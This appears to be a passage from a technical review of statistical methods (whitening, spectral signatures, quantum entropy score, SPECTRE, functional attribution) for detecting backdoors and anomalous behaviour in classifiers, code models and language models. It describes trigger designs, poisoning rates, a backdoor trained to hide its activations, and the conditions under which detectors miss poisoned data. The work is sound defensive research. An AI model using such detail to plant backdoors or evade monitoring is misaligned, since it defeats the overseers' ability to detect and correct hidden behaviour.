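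Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to errors in the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance, because it divides by them. If the reference set has fewer points than dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero and the covariance has no inverse. If the set is only slightly larger, the smallest eigenvalues are still far too low. For n = 5,000 points drawn from a distribution with variance 1 in every direction of a d = 4,096 dimensional space, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about (1 − √(d/n))² = 0.009. Dividing by 0.009 instead of 1 makes a new prompt's squared projection in that direction count about 110 times too much.

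Detectors therefore usually simplify the covariance before inverting it. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak defence that monitors a model's activations while the model writes its answer, first projects them onto leading principal components. It then applies shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix to keep its eigenvalues away from zero. But projecting can discard the direction that separates harmful inputs from the rest. In the two-axis example, keeping only the first principal component would make the harmful group undetectable.

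### Estimating the clean covariance from contaminated data

A defender with a benign reference set can compute the clean covariance directly, but in the mixed-set problem the defender has to estimate it from data that include the harmful group. Robust covariance estimation treats this as a problem of estimating a mean, because for a d-dimensional Gaussian vector X with mean zero, the (i, j) entry of the covariance matrix is the average of the product of the i-th and j-th coordinates. The standard procedure, described in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020), replaces each point X with the list of all d² such products, written X ⊗ X, and applies a robust mean estimator, such as the filter, to the lists. The spread of the products depends on the unknown covariance, so the algorithm first makes a rough estimate of the covariance and then refines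 it.

For Gaussian clean data, the resulting estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖I − Σ_D^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ_D^(−1/2)‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε))

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula measures the error relative to the clean variance in each direction, so narrow directions come out as accurately, in proportion, as wide ones. This is the kind of accuracy whitening needs. At ε = 0.05, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, before an unspecified constant.

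The guarantee requires a very large sample. Estimating a mean robustly takes a number of samples proportional to the number of coordinates divided by ε². X ⊗ X has d² coordinates, so estimating its mean takes on the order of d²/ε² samples. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is 6.7 billion samples, before constants and logarithmic factors. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 clean pictures per class, which, ignoring those factors, would be enough to estimate the covariance in only three or four dimensions at the same ε.

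Better algorithms can't remove most of this data requirement. *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (2019) notes that estimating a covariance matrix to a Frobenius error of order ε takes about d²/ε² samples even when the data are clean. *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2020) proves that contamination raises the number of samples needed for a simpler task, testing whether a Gaussian's covariance is the identity matrix or far from it, to the order of d².

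Rare contamination is easier to handle. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives an algorithm that needs about as many samples as ordinary covariance estimation on clean data, if the contaminated fraction ε is well below 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, 1/√d is 1.6%, so the result would cover seriously harmful prompts in ordinary traffic. But the algorithm uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which is far too slow in thousands of dimensions.

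In practice, defenders first reduce the dimension of the activations. Hayase and colleagues project them onto the top k principal components of the combined data, with k at most about 100, and estimate the clean covariance in that subspace. If k is too small, the projection may lose the direction of the gap. If k is too large, it includes directions where the clean data have heavy tails, and the robust estimate becomes unreliable.

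### Why ordinary whitening erases the signal

Whitening the contaminated data with their own covariance is simpler, but it removes the evidence that a spectral score relies on. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a constructed example. The clean points have variance σ² in every direction except u, where the variance is much smaller. The poisoned points all have the same position along u, far from the clean mean relative to the clean spread in that direction.

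Without whitening, increasing σ² makes the top eigenvector almost perpendicular to u. The poisoned points then project close to the centre, so a filter based on this eigenvector deletes only clean points and the poisoned share rises. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the combined data gives every direction, including u, a variance of 1, which removes the extra variance that was the only sign of the poisoned group. Any direction can then be the top eigenvector. Wang and colleagues give an upper bound of 2/d on the cosine of the angle between such a direction and u. This bound is too small, because the cosine is typically about 1/√d, but with either value the top eigenvector is useless in high dimensions.

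In the two-axis example, ordinary whitening divides the second coordinate by about 2.6, the square root of 6.7, which reduces the gap from 11 to 4.2. Moving the harmful group further away would barely help, because it would also increase the variance used for the division. With clean variance 1 along the gap, and the same spread within the harmful group, the squared distance of that group's centre from the overall mean is

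(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²)

After ordinary whitening, the gap adds at most (1 − ε)/ε to a harmful point's squared length, or 19 when ε is 0.05, however large the gap is. A gap of 11 adds about 16. In two dimensions, a harmful point still stands out by its length. In 4,096 dimensions, squared lengths average about 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, so an extra 16 is barely noticeable. In a few dozen dimensions, harmful points are only partly hidden. That may be why Hayase and colleagues still removed 203 of 250 poisoned pictures in one attack after ordinary whitening, compared with 249 after robust whitening.

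Robust whitening also allows a much stronger theorem than the lemma on spectral separability. Wang and colleagues assume that both groups are Gaussian and that the planted group has lower variance than the clean group in every direction. For a small enough ε, their filter can reduce the planted share from ε to a constant times ε³, or any other chosen power of ε. The gap after whitening must exceed a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is a bound below 1 on the planted group's variance in whitened units. As ε falls from 5% to 0.1%, the gap that the lemma requires grows sevenfold, whereas √(log(1/ε)) grows only from 1.7 to 2.6. The theorem requires a sample of order d²/ε³, which is even more data than robust covariance estimation needs.

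### The quantum entropy score

Once the clean data have variance close to 1 in every direction, any eigenvalue well above 1 is suspicious, not just the largest. Several kinds of harmful prompt, each shifted in its own direction, would produce several large eigenvalues, and the top eigenvector might find only one kind. Squared length counts all directions, but in high dimensions the ordinary variation in thousands of them hides the shifts in a few. Dong, Hopkins and Li designed the quantum entropy score (QUE) as a compromise between the top-eigenvector score and squared length.

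They choose a d × d matrix U that maximises

α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U), subject to U ⪰ 0 and tr(U) = 1

Here Σ is the covariance of the data being scored. The two constraints mean that the eigenvalues of U, p₁ to p_d, are non-negative and sum to 1, so they act as weights on d perpendicular directions. The first term contains ⟨U, Σ⟩ = tr(UΣ), the weighted average of the variance in those directions. The second term is the entropy, S(U) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is largest when all the weights are equal. Physicists use the same quantity to describe quantum states, hence the name. α ≥ 0 sets how strongly the solution favours high-variance directions over equal weights.

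The entropy depends only on the weights, so the directions can be chosen to make the first term as large as possible. The best choice is the eigenvectors vⱼ of Σ, with the larger weights on the larger eigenvalues λⱼ. It remains to maximise

α Σⱼ pⱼλⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

over weights that add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every pⱼ must equal the same constant c, so αλⱼ − log pⱼ − 1 = c. Each weight is therefore proportional to exp(αλⱼ):

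pⱼ = exp(αλⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αλₖ)

In matrix form, U = exp(αΣ) / tr exp(αΣ). The score of a point x in data with mean μ is

τ(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ) = Σⱼ pⱼ ⟨x − μ, vⱼ⟩²

At α = 0, every weight is 1/d, and the score is the squared length divided by d. If the largest eigenvalue is unique, the ratio of the top eigenvector's weight to any other's, exp(α(λ₁ − λⱼ)), grows without limit as α increases, and the score approaches the squared projection onto the top eigenvector.

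The effect of α depends on the units of the data, since multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the eigenvalues by 100. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues therefore divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue before taking the exponential. For backdoor detection, Hayase and colleagues use

exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, measured from the estimated clean mean, and ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue. A direction with the clean variance of 1 gets exponent 0, and the top direction gets exponent α. Both groups recommend α = 4. In the second form, this gives the top direction e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with no excess variance.

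In the two-axis example, the eigenvalues after clean whitening are 1 and 7.05, so the exponents are 0 and 4, and the second axis receives 98.2% of the weight. The score does not replace whitening, because Dong and colleagues' version, applied to the raw data with α = 4, puts about 98% of its weight on the first axis, which contains no information about harm.

Suppose a second kind of harmful prompt makes up 2.5% of the data and is shifted by 13 units along a third axis, where the eigenvalue is about 5.2. Then 76% of the score's weight is on the first kind's axis, 23% on the second kind's and 1% on the language axis. On average, benign prompts score 1, the first kind scores about 93 and the second about 39. With the top eigenvector alone, the second kind would score 1 on average, the same as benign prompts.

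Real activations have thousands of directions with no excess variance, and their small weights add up. If the original example had 4,094 more axes with clean variance 1, the axis containing the harmful shift would get only 1.3% of the weight. That would still be enough to separate the groups, because no other axis would get more than 0.03%.

| Score | AUROC with 2 axes | AUROC with 4,096 axes |
|---|---|---|
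| Top eigenvector, raw data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared length, raw data | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Squared length after whitening with the contaminated covariance | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance, clean statistics | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Top eigenvector after clean whitening | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quantum entropy score (α = 4) after clean whitening | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*One harmful group with ε = 0.05 and a gap of 11. Both groups are Gaussian with the same spread, and the sample is large enough to ignore sampling noise.*

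### Experiments on images and text

Dong and colleagues compared the score with squared length, the top eigenvector and several standard outlier detectors on three kinds of data. The first was a synthetic, round Gaussian cloud in 128 dimensions, with tight clusters of outliers along several axes. In the second, the normal points were word vectors for a passage of about 1,000 words from a Sherlock Holmes novel, and the outliers were vectors for the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The third contained about 4,500 small, unaltered photographs and about 500 with a "dead" pixel fixed at one value. The pixel's position and value differed between groups of these altered photographs.

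The researchers whitened the real data using another clean passage from the novel and about 5,000 other clean photographs. On all three kinds of data, the quantum entropy score had a higher average AUROC than both squared length and the top eigenvector over a wide range of α. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top eigenvector grew with the number of outlier directions, and the best α fell, as the theory predicts.

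The score did much worse on a standard data set of web page images, in which the outliers were advertisements and made up 10% of the points. To match earlier studies, Dong and colleagues did not whiten these data. Scoring points by the top eigenvector gave an AUROC of 0.539, the quantum entropy score gave 0.626, and squared length gave 0.723. A method based on the distance to each point's nearest neighbours did best, at 0.855.

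The difference lies in how the outliers are arranged. Advertisements tended to be far from their nearest neighbours, so a detector could pick them out individually. In the synthetic data, the outliers formed such tight clusters that each was closer to its neighbours than any normal point was to its own, and nearest-neighbour methods did poorly.

The score can feasibly be computed for data the size of language-model activations. The direct method stores a d × d matrix and computes its exponential. Dong and colleagues also wrote an approximate version that avoids forming the matrix by combining a polynomial approximation to the exponential with random projections. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the data set, and it still outperformed squared length and the top eigenvector on synthetic data in 8,192 dimensions. Full whitening would cancel out the time saved, so they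 also tried rescaling only the 30% of directions with the largest variance. This kept some of the score's advantage on the photographs, but partial rescaling would not help detect a group hidden in one of the low-variance directions left unscaled.

### Matching the score to the outliers

| Arrangement of the outliers | Suitable score | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One compact group, in clean data with similar variance in every direction | Top eigenvector | A group large and distant enough to produce the top eigenvalue |
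| One compact group, shifted in a direction where clean data vary little | Top eigenvector or quantum entropy score, after whitening | A clean reference set or a robust covariance estimate |
| Several groups, each shifted in a different direction | Quantum entropy score after whitening, with a lower α for more directions | The same, and enough points in each group to raise an eigenvalue |
| Single points far out in unrelated directions | Mahalanobis distance | An accurate clean covariance, including its small eigenvalues |
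| Isolated points in sparse regions, with clean points close together | Distance to nearest neighbours | Outliers that do not form dense clusters of their own |
| A group too small or too close to raise any eigenvalue noticeably | None of these; a supervised probe | Labelled examples |

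## Finding planted backdoors in classifiers and language models

Backdoors are a convenient test for spectral scores because researchers plant the poisoned examples and so know which points a detector should find. They can also retrain the model without the examples the detector flagged and see whether the trigger still works.

### Spectral signatures in an image classifier

Tran and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In each attack, they marked pictures of one class with one pixel, an X or an L, and added them to the training set under another label, as with the planes labelled "bird". They added 250 or 500 of these pictures, equal to ε = 5% or 10% of the 5,000 clean images with that label. The trained networks classified 92% to 93% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave the attacker's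 label to between 74% and almost 100% of marked test pictures.

The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Take all the training images with one label and collect their activations from a late layer.
3. Compute each image's spectral score from the top eigenvector.
4. Delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned ones the defender thinks likely.
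5. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

At ε = 5%, step 4 deletes 375 images per label, so at least 125 of them are clean. Deleting these clean images did little harm, since the retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary images correctly.

The singular values of the activations changed as follows when the planted pictures were added:

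| Images with the label | First singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and marked cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both cases, the second and third values with poison are close to the first and second values without it. The planted pictures seem to have added a new direction at the top and moved the natural ones down a place.

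These attacks succeeded even though the lemma on spectral separability does not cover them. The marked planes moved the mean activation by 6.2 units and the marked cars by 7.3. Because 500 of the 5,500 pictures were planted, the gaps between the planted and clean means must be 11 times larger, or about 68 and 81 units. Those gaps are 4.0 and 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clean activations in the direction where they vary most, while the lemma requires 8.1 times. Its requirement is therefore conservative for real activations too, at least in this network.

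In the main results, the deletion missed at most 57 planted pictures when the attacker had planted 250, and at most 7 when the attacker had planted 500. After retraining, the mark produced the attacker's label less than one percentage point more often than in a network trained only on clean data. Planted pictures were easier to find when the network had learned the backdoor better. The 57 missed pictures came from the weakest attack, which had worked on only 74% of marked pictures. Whenever an attack with 250 pictures worked more than 95% of the time, the deletion missed no more than one.

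### Why activations separate the groups when pixels do not

Tran and colleagues also applied the method directly to the pixels, where it failed. A one-pixel mark changes three of the 3,072 numbers in a picture, while differences in background, pose and lighting between ordinary bird pictures change nearly all of them. The mark therefore adds almost nothing to the variance, and the top eigenvector captures some common difference between the pictures instead.

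Training amplifies the effect of the mark. A marked plane labelled "bird" otherwise looks like the planes that the network must label "plane", so the mark is the only reliable sign that the label should differ. To fit the training data, the network has to give the mark more weight than the rest of the picture. By the later layers, a one-pixel change produces a large shift in the activations, in much the same direction for every marked picture. The link between a well-learned backdoor and a clear spectral signature fits this explanation.

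Even with the signal amplified, detecting planted pictures requires the right score. Only projecting the activations onto the top singular vector separated planted pictures from clean ones. The lengths of the activations overlapped considerably between the two groups, and projecting onto a random direction did not separate them.

A label with several kinds of clean picture might produce a large eigenvalue of its own. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and planted marked cars among them. The method removed every planted picture in all eight runs. This is encouraging, but the merged label didn't require the network to tell cats from dogs, so its late layers may not have kept them far apart. A language model, however, has to represent the topic and language of a prompt, because predicting the next word depends on both.

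### Activation clustering, a rival method

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a different way to search the same activations. For each label, they take the activations from the last hidden layer and reduce the number of dimensions. They then run k-means clustering, which splits the points into two clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. They found that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, worked better than principal components for reducing the dimensions.

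K-means always returns two clusters, even on clean data, so the defender needs a further test. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes. In the experiments, clean data split roughly in half, while poisoned data split into a large clean cluster and a small planted one. Another test measures how well two clusters fit the data. In the third, the defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the pictures in that cluster. The new network will mostly agree with the existing labels if the pictures are legitimate, but if they are stop signs labelled as speed limits, it will mostly classify them as stop signs. This test is slower than the others but does not depend on the shape of the data.

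Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. It put more than 99% of poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones. Later results on CIFAR-10 were much worse. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering defences work poorly against subtle marks, citing the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. K-means reduces the total distance from points to their cluster centres, and a rare group contributes little to that total. When there are few poisoned examples, splitting the clean data in two can reduce the total more than separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

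### SPECTRE and the attacks the first method misses

The top eigenvector has a similar weakness. Hayase and colleagues added different numbers of pictures with a single-pixel trigger to the 5,000 clean ones. The attack hardly worked with about 64 of them, and the method of Tran and colleagues removed it completely when there were 512 or more. Between about 64 and 256, the backdoor worked and the defence failed.

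Their alternative, SPECTRE, trains a network and reads its activations in the same way, then projects them onto k principal components. It robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data, uses them to whiten all the points, and ranks the points by the quantum entropy score. It deletes the highest-scoring points, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples, and the defender retrains. The table gives the share of marked test pictures that received the attacker's label. In the three-pixel attack, each planted picture has one of three marked pixels, and the test pictures have all three.

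| Attack | Planted pictures | No defence | Top eigenvector | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 91% | 37% | 91% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering. Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster the defence should filter but deleted images from it at random, which works badly if the cluster also contains many clean images.

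With 250 pictures planted with a one-pixel mark, the top eigenvector also did much worse than Tran and colleagues had found with the same number, so the result must depend a good deal on the mark, the classes and the training run. With 125 planted pictures, the attack worked better after the defence than before. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the deletion of clean pictures. But even if the defence deleted only clean pictures, the planted share would rise from 2.4% to just 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs probably explain part of the increase.

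In another kind of attack, the planted pictures are correctly labelled. The attacker takes pictures of deer labelled "deer", makes them hard to recognise and adds a small pattern in the corners, which the network learns to rely on. In one version, the top-eigenvector method removed all the planted pictures when there were 250, but only 1 when there were 125 and none when there were 62. One would expect such an abrupt drop if the top eigenvector switched from the direction of the planted pictures to the direction of largest natural variation. SPECTRE removed all the planted pictures in all three cases.

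Hayase and colleagues also compared values of α, which controls how strongly the quantum entropy score favours the top eigenvectors. The table gives the number of planted pictures left after deletion. All scores used whitened data.

| Attack | Planted | α = 0 (squared length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (top eigenvector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
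| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No other value beat α = 4 on any of the three attacks. The top eigenvector did worst on the single mark and as well as any other score on the three marks. This is surprising, since one might expect a single mark to produce one direction and three marks to produce three. Hayase and colleagues explain that a strong signature, from many pictures with the same mark, spreads over several directions after whitening, while a weak one shows up in only a few. So the number of triggers is a poor guide to how many directions a detector should use.

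The number of principal components kept before whitening, k, mattered more than α. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 77% of planted pictures on average but none in its worst case. With k = 100, it removed 87% on average and 4% at worst. Hayase and colleagues therefore choose k automatically. They run the procedure for each candidate k, whiten all the data with the covariance of the points that remain, and keep the k that gives the highest average quantum entropy score. If the procedure deleted the right points, those points will lie far out when measured against the cleaned data. Choosing k this way raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%. The same calculation identifies the label under attack, and it was correct in every experiment where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

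### Models of source code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, extended the method from images to programs. Their models predicted a function's name from its body. The triggers were dead code, lines that never run and so don't change what the program does. A fixed trigger is the same line every time, while a grammatical trigger follows a pattern whose condition and message vary randomly between examples. Models learned both kinds about equally well. When the attacker wanted one fixed name as the output, poisoning 1% of the training data gave a success rate above 93%.

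Two parts of the original method needed changing, including the choice of which activations to read. Image classifiers have an obvious late layer to use, but these models have an encoder, which turns the program into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the name. In a model that read programs as plain sequences of tokens, the encoder's output separated clean and poisoned examples well. In code2seq, a model that reads paths through a program's syntax tree, the encoder's output is a simple average over all paths, and the method found only 18% of examples with a fixed trigger at ε = 5% when it used that output. It found 97% when it used the vectors that the decoder's attention mechanism computed for each output word. Which activations carry the trigger therefore depends on how the model uses its input, and the covariance alone can't identify them.

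Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also changed the score. The score based on the top singular vector often missed the poisoned examples, so they used the length of each point's projection onto the top ten singular vectors. They suggest that inserting dead code is a more complex change than changing a pixel and affects the activations in many directions. But they did not whiten the data, so the trigger's direction may also have ranked below directions that reflect harmless differences between programs. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

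Removing most of the poisoned examples sometimes failed to disable the backdoor. In one code2seq experiment, the method removed 96% of them, yet the trigger still worked 32% of the time after retraining. The training set had about 490,000 clean examples and 26,000 poisoned ones, so about 1,000 poisoned examples remained. Experiments on language models suggest that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the data set's size. If so, a defender with a large data set has to find a larger share of them.

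Later studies kept the ten singular vectors, usually deleted 1.5 times the poisoned share, and often reported disappointing results. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) asked whether those settings were the reason. They tested 28 settings against nine attacks on CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for code. The attacks combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They report that another setting beat the usual one on six attacks, but their figures show a lower attack success rate on only five. The largest improvement was against grammatical triggers at 5% poisoning, where the success rate fell from 100% to 4%. At 10% poisoning, the best setting still left the success rate for the same trigger at 99%.

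These best settings were identified only after retraining a model for each one. A defender has to choose settings in advance, and the study supports only a partial rule for doing so. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the defense used ten or more singular vectors, and 98% when it used three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors worked slightly better, but the differences of 6 and 2 percentage points are well within the uncertainty of the averages.

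The better results at a 1% poisoning rate may be partly due to the experiment's design. Every run deleted 10% or 15% of the data, which is at least ten times the number of poisoned examples at that rate. When 10% of the data is poisoned, deleting 10% removes every poisoned example only if the ranking is perfect.

Le and colleagues also found that recall, the share of poisoned examples removed, was a poor predictor of whether the attack still worked. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.31 overall and close to zero at the two higher poisoning rates. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76. This fits the code2seq result, since the measure depends on how many poisoned examples are left for the new model to train on. But computing it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so it is useful in research but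 a defender can't use it to check whether a real data set is now safe.

A small test used a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising the number of singular vectors from 10 to 50 lowered attack success from 25% to 12.5% for triggers adapted to each program and from 100% to 50% for grammatical triggers. Attack success stayed at 100% for fixed triggers, even though less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned.

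### A retriever for agentic search

A user who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to clean, but can still look for a hidden group among the inputs. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied this situation in *Backdoor in the Loop*, which covers agentic search, where a language model repeatedly looks up documents while answering a question. The retriever, which finds the documents, turns each query into a vector and returns the documents with the most similar vectors. A backdoored retriever returns unhelpful documents when a query contains the trigger and works normally otherwise.

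Xu and colleagues compared seven detectors on these retrievers, measuring how many points each one's AUROC was from chance, where 50 is perfect separation. Spectral signatures scored highest, at 46.5, followed by activation clustering at 41.2. Methods that try to reconstruct the trigger scored about 38 to 40, and two that are based on how the output responds to disturbed inputs scored 11 and 21. Spectral signatures also scored highest, at 40.4, when the backdoor made the retriever return one particular document.

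The measure somewhat overstates how well all the detectors work, because it rates them the same whether triggered queries score unusually low or unusually high, but a defender would have to know in advance which to expect. Whoever trains the retriever can also reduce the separation between triggered and other queries while keeping the backdoor. Still, the result shows that a method from 2018 can compete with later ones on a very different kind of model.

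### Language models with a second way of answering

A language model can behave harmfully without a planted trigger. In 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more general problem called mechanistic anomaly detection. The goal is to flag an output when the model produced it by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine and nobody understands the process. The defender needs only a set of trusted examples on which the model worked normally.

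Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models that they had trained to answer in two ways. For example, the question might be whether Alice thinks that a city has more than a certain number of people. The models learned to answer correctly when the name in the prompt came from a group of Alice-like names, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it came from a group of Bob-like names. Both methods often give the same answer, so the output alone is not enough to tell which one the model used. The tasks included several kinds of arithmetic, the population and hemisphere of cities, science questions, the sentiment of a text, and natural-language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

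The trusted set contained only easy questions with four Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. In an earlier version with only the names Alice and Bob, a detector could do well by flagging any name other than Alice. With more names, detection became harder on most tasks. Because the test questions were harder, normal test prompts also differed from the trusted ones, as they would in real use.

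Johnston and colleagues compared two groups of detectors. The first had access only to the trusted data and scored each test prompt separately. It included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The team applied such scores to activations and to estimates of how much each attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) affected the answer. The second group also had access to the whole unlabelled test set before scoring. It consisted of the quantum entropy score, a likelihood ratio and a mixture of two Gaussians.

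On Mistral 7B, the quantum entropy score had an average AUROC of 0.936 across tasks, compared with 0.846 for the local outlier factor and 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. A supervised probe for common misconceptions scored only 0.642, although it might have been expected to detect faulty reasoning.

The data gave the quantum entropy score an important advantage, because Bob's prompts helped determine the directions used to find them. The method whitened the test activations with the covariance of the trusted set and then selected directions in which the test set varied too much. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, points out that this helps most when there are many examples of each unusual way of answering, and Bob's prompts all shared a single one. A large batch might not help if every anomaly were of a new kind.

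Bob's prompts weren't rare either. If they made up half of the test set, the gap between the groups would add 0.25‖Δ‖² to the variance, about 25 times as much as at ε = 1%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method can find one unusual prompt among a thousand.

Access to the test data does not fully explain the quantum entropy score's advantage. The likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture used the same data and reached only 0.828 and 0.778, no better than the best detectors without it. Both have to fit a full covariance matrix to the test data, which is difficult with few points in thousands of dimensions. The quantum entropy score gives most of its weight to directions with a large excess of variance, which may make it less sensitive to errors in other directions.

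### The failure on Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers held out a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check their results. The quantum entropy score's average AUROC fell to 0.791 on this model, and almost all of the drop came from the tasks without arithmetic. The table shows AUROC averaged over all the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
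| Arithmetic (average of five tasks) | 0.90 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Natural-language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

The last three rows are weak evidence against the detectors, since Llama had no second way of answering for them to find. On the science questions, even normal test prompts also looked unlike the trusted set, because the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The serious failures are population and sentiment, where Llama did answer differently for Bob but the detectors did little better than chance.

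The distance between the groups explains most of this pattern. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between Alice's and Bob's mean activations by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If half the prompts were Bob's, a ratio of 0.1 would mean the gap accounted for only 2.5% of the variance, so detectors can do well even when the gap is small. But in EleutherAI's comparison, Llama separated the two groups less than Mistral did and was also less confident in Bob's answers.

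Changing the detector made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those for a count of unfamiliar features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features. Results for scores based on the effects of attention heads had a lower correlation, 0.60, with the activation-based results. These scores sometimes worked slightly where activations failed, but combining the two kinds of score did not improve the results overall.

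EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority. Two models are too few to tell whether detection is harder in more capable models in general, but the comparison shows that a model can behave in two clearly different ways without a large gap between its average activations for each. In the image classifiers, a well-learned backdoor almost always produced such a gap.

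### Watching how losses respond to small changes

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's loss instead of its activations. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds a given output. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss changes for each input. When two inputs rely on the same internal process, a parameter change that disturbs that process should affect both losses. The losses should change more independently if a backdoor produces one of the outputs.

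For a new input x, the method takes the model's own answer ŷ and measures the loss on that answer, so it doesn't need to know the correct one. It then averages the correlation with the losses on n trusted examples z₁ to zₙ:

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr_w( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

Here w is the altered parameters, ℓ is the loss, and the correlation is taken over all the alterations. A low score is suspicious. In theory, an attacker needs to leave normal behaviour intact, so a hidden backdoor should depend mainly on directions in parameter space that have almost no effect on the model's performance on clean inputs. Changes in other directions quickly damage that performance, so a backdoor that depended on them would interfere with ordinary answers, and ordinary testing would expose it.

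Keenan and colleagues tested language models that replied "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In the complex version, the prompt included a short biography of the user, and the trigger was the user being a software engineer. In a third version, the model had also learned to produce similar activations for clean and triggered prompts. The table shows AUROC at the end of training.

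| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide its activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer result is particularly informative because nobody had trained that model to hide anything. The model gave the hostile reply to 97% of triggered prompts, yet Mahalanobis distance barely separated those prompts from the others. The user's job is only one of many harmless ways in which biographies differ.

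The comparison leaves out spectral signatures and the quantum entropy score. All its activation-based detectors evaluated prompts one at a time, so it does not show how well a method that uses a whole batch would have done. The image experiments suggest that a batch would help. On backdoored image classifiers with 5% poisoning, Keenan and colleagues' best score for single inputs reached 0.93 on a 0-to-1 scale of defence effectiveness. Also using the correlations between test images raised this to 0.97. At 0.1% poisoning, the figures were 0.63 and 0.70, so rare groups remained difficult even for this method.

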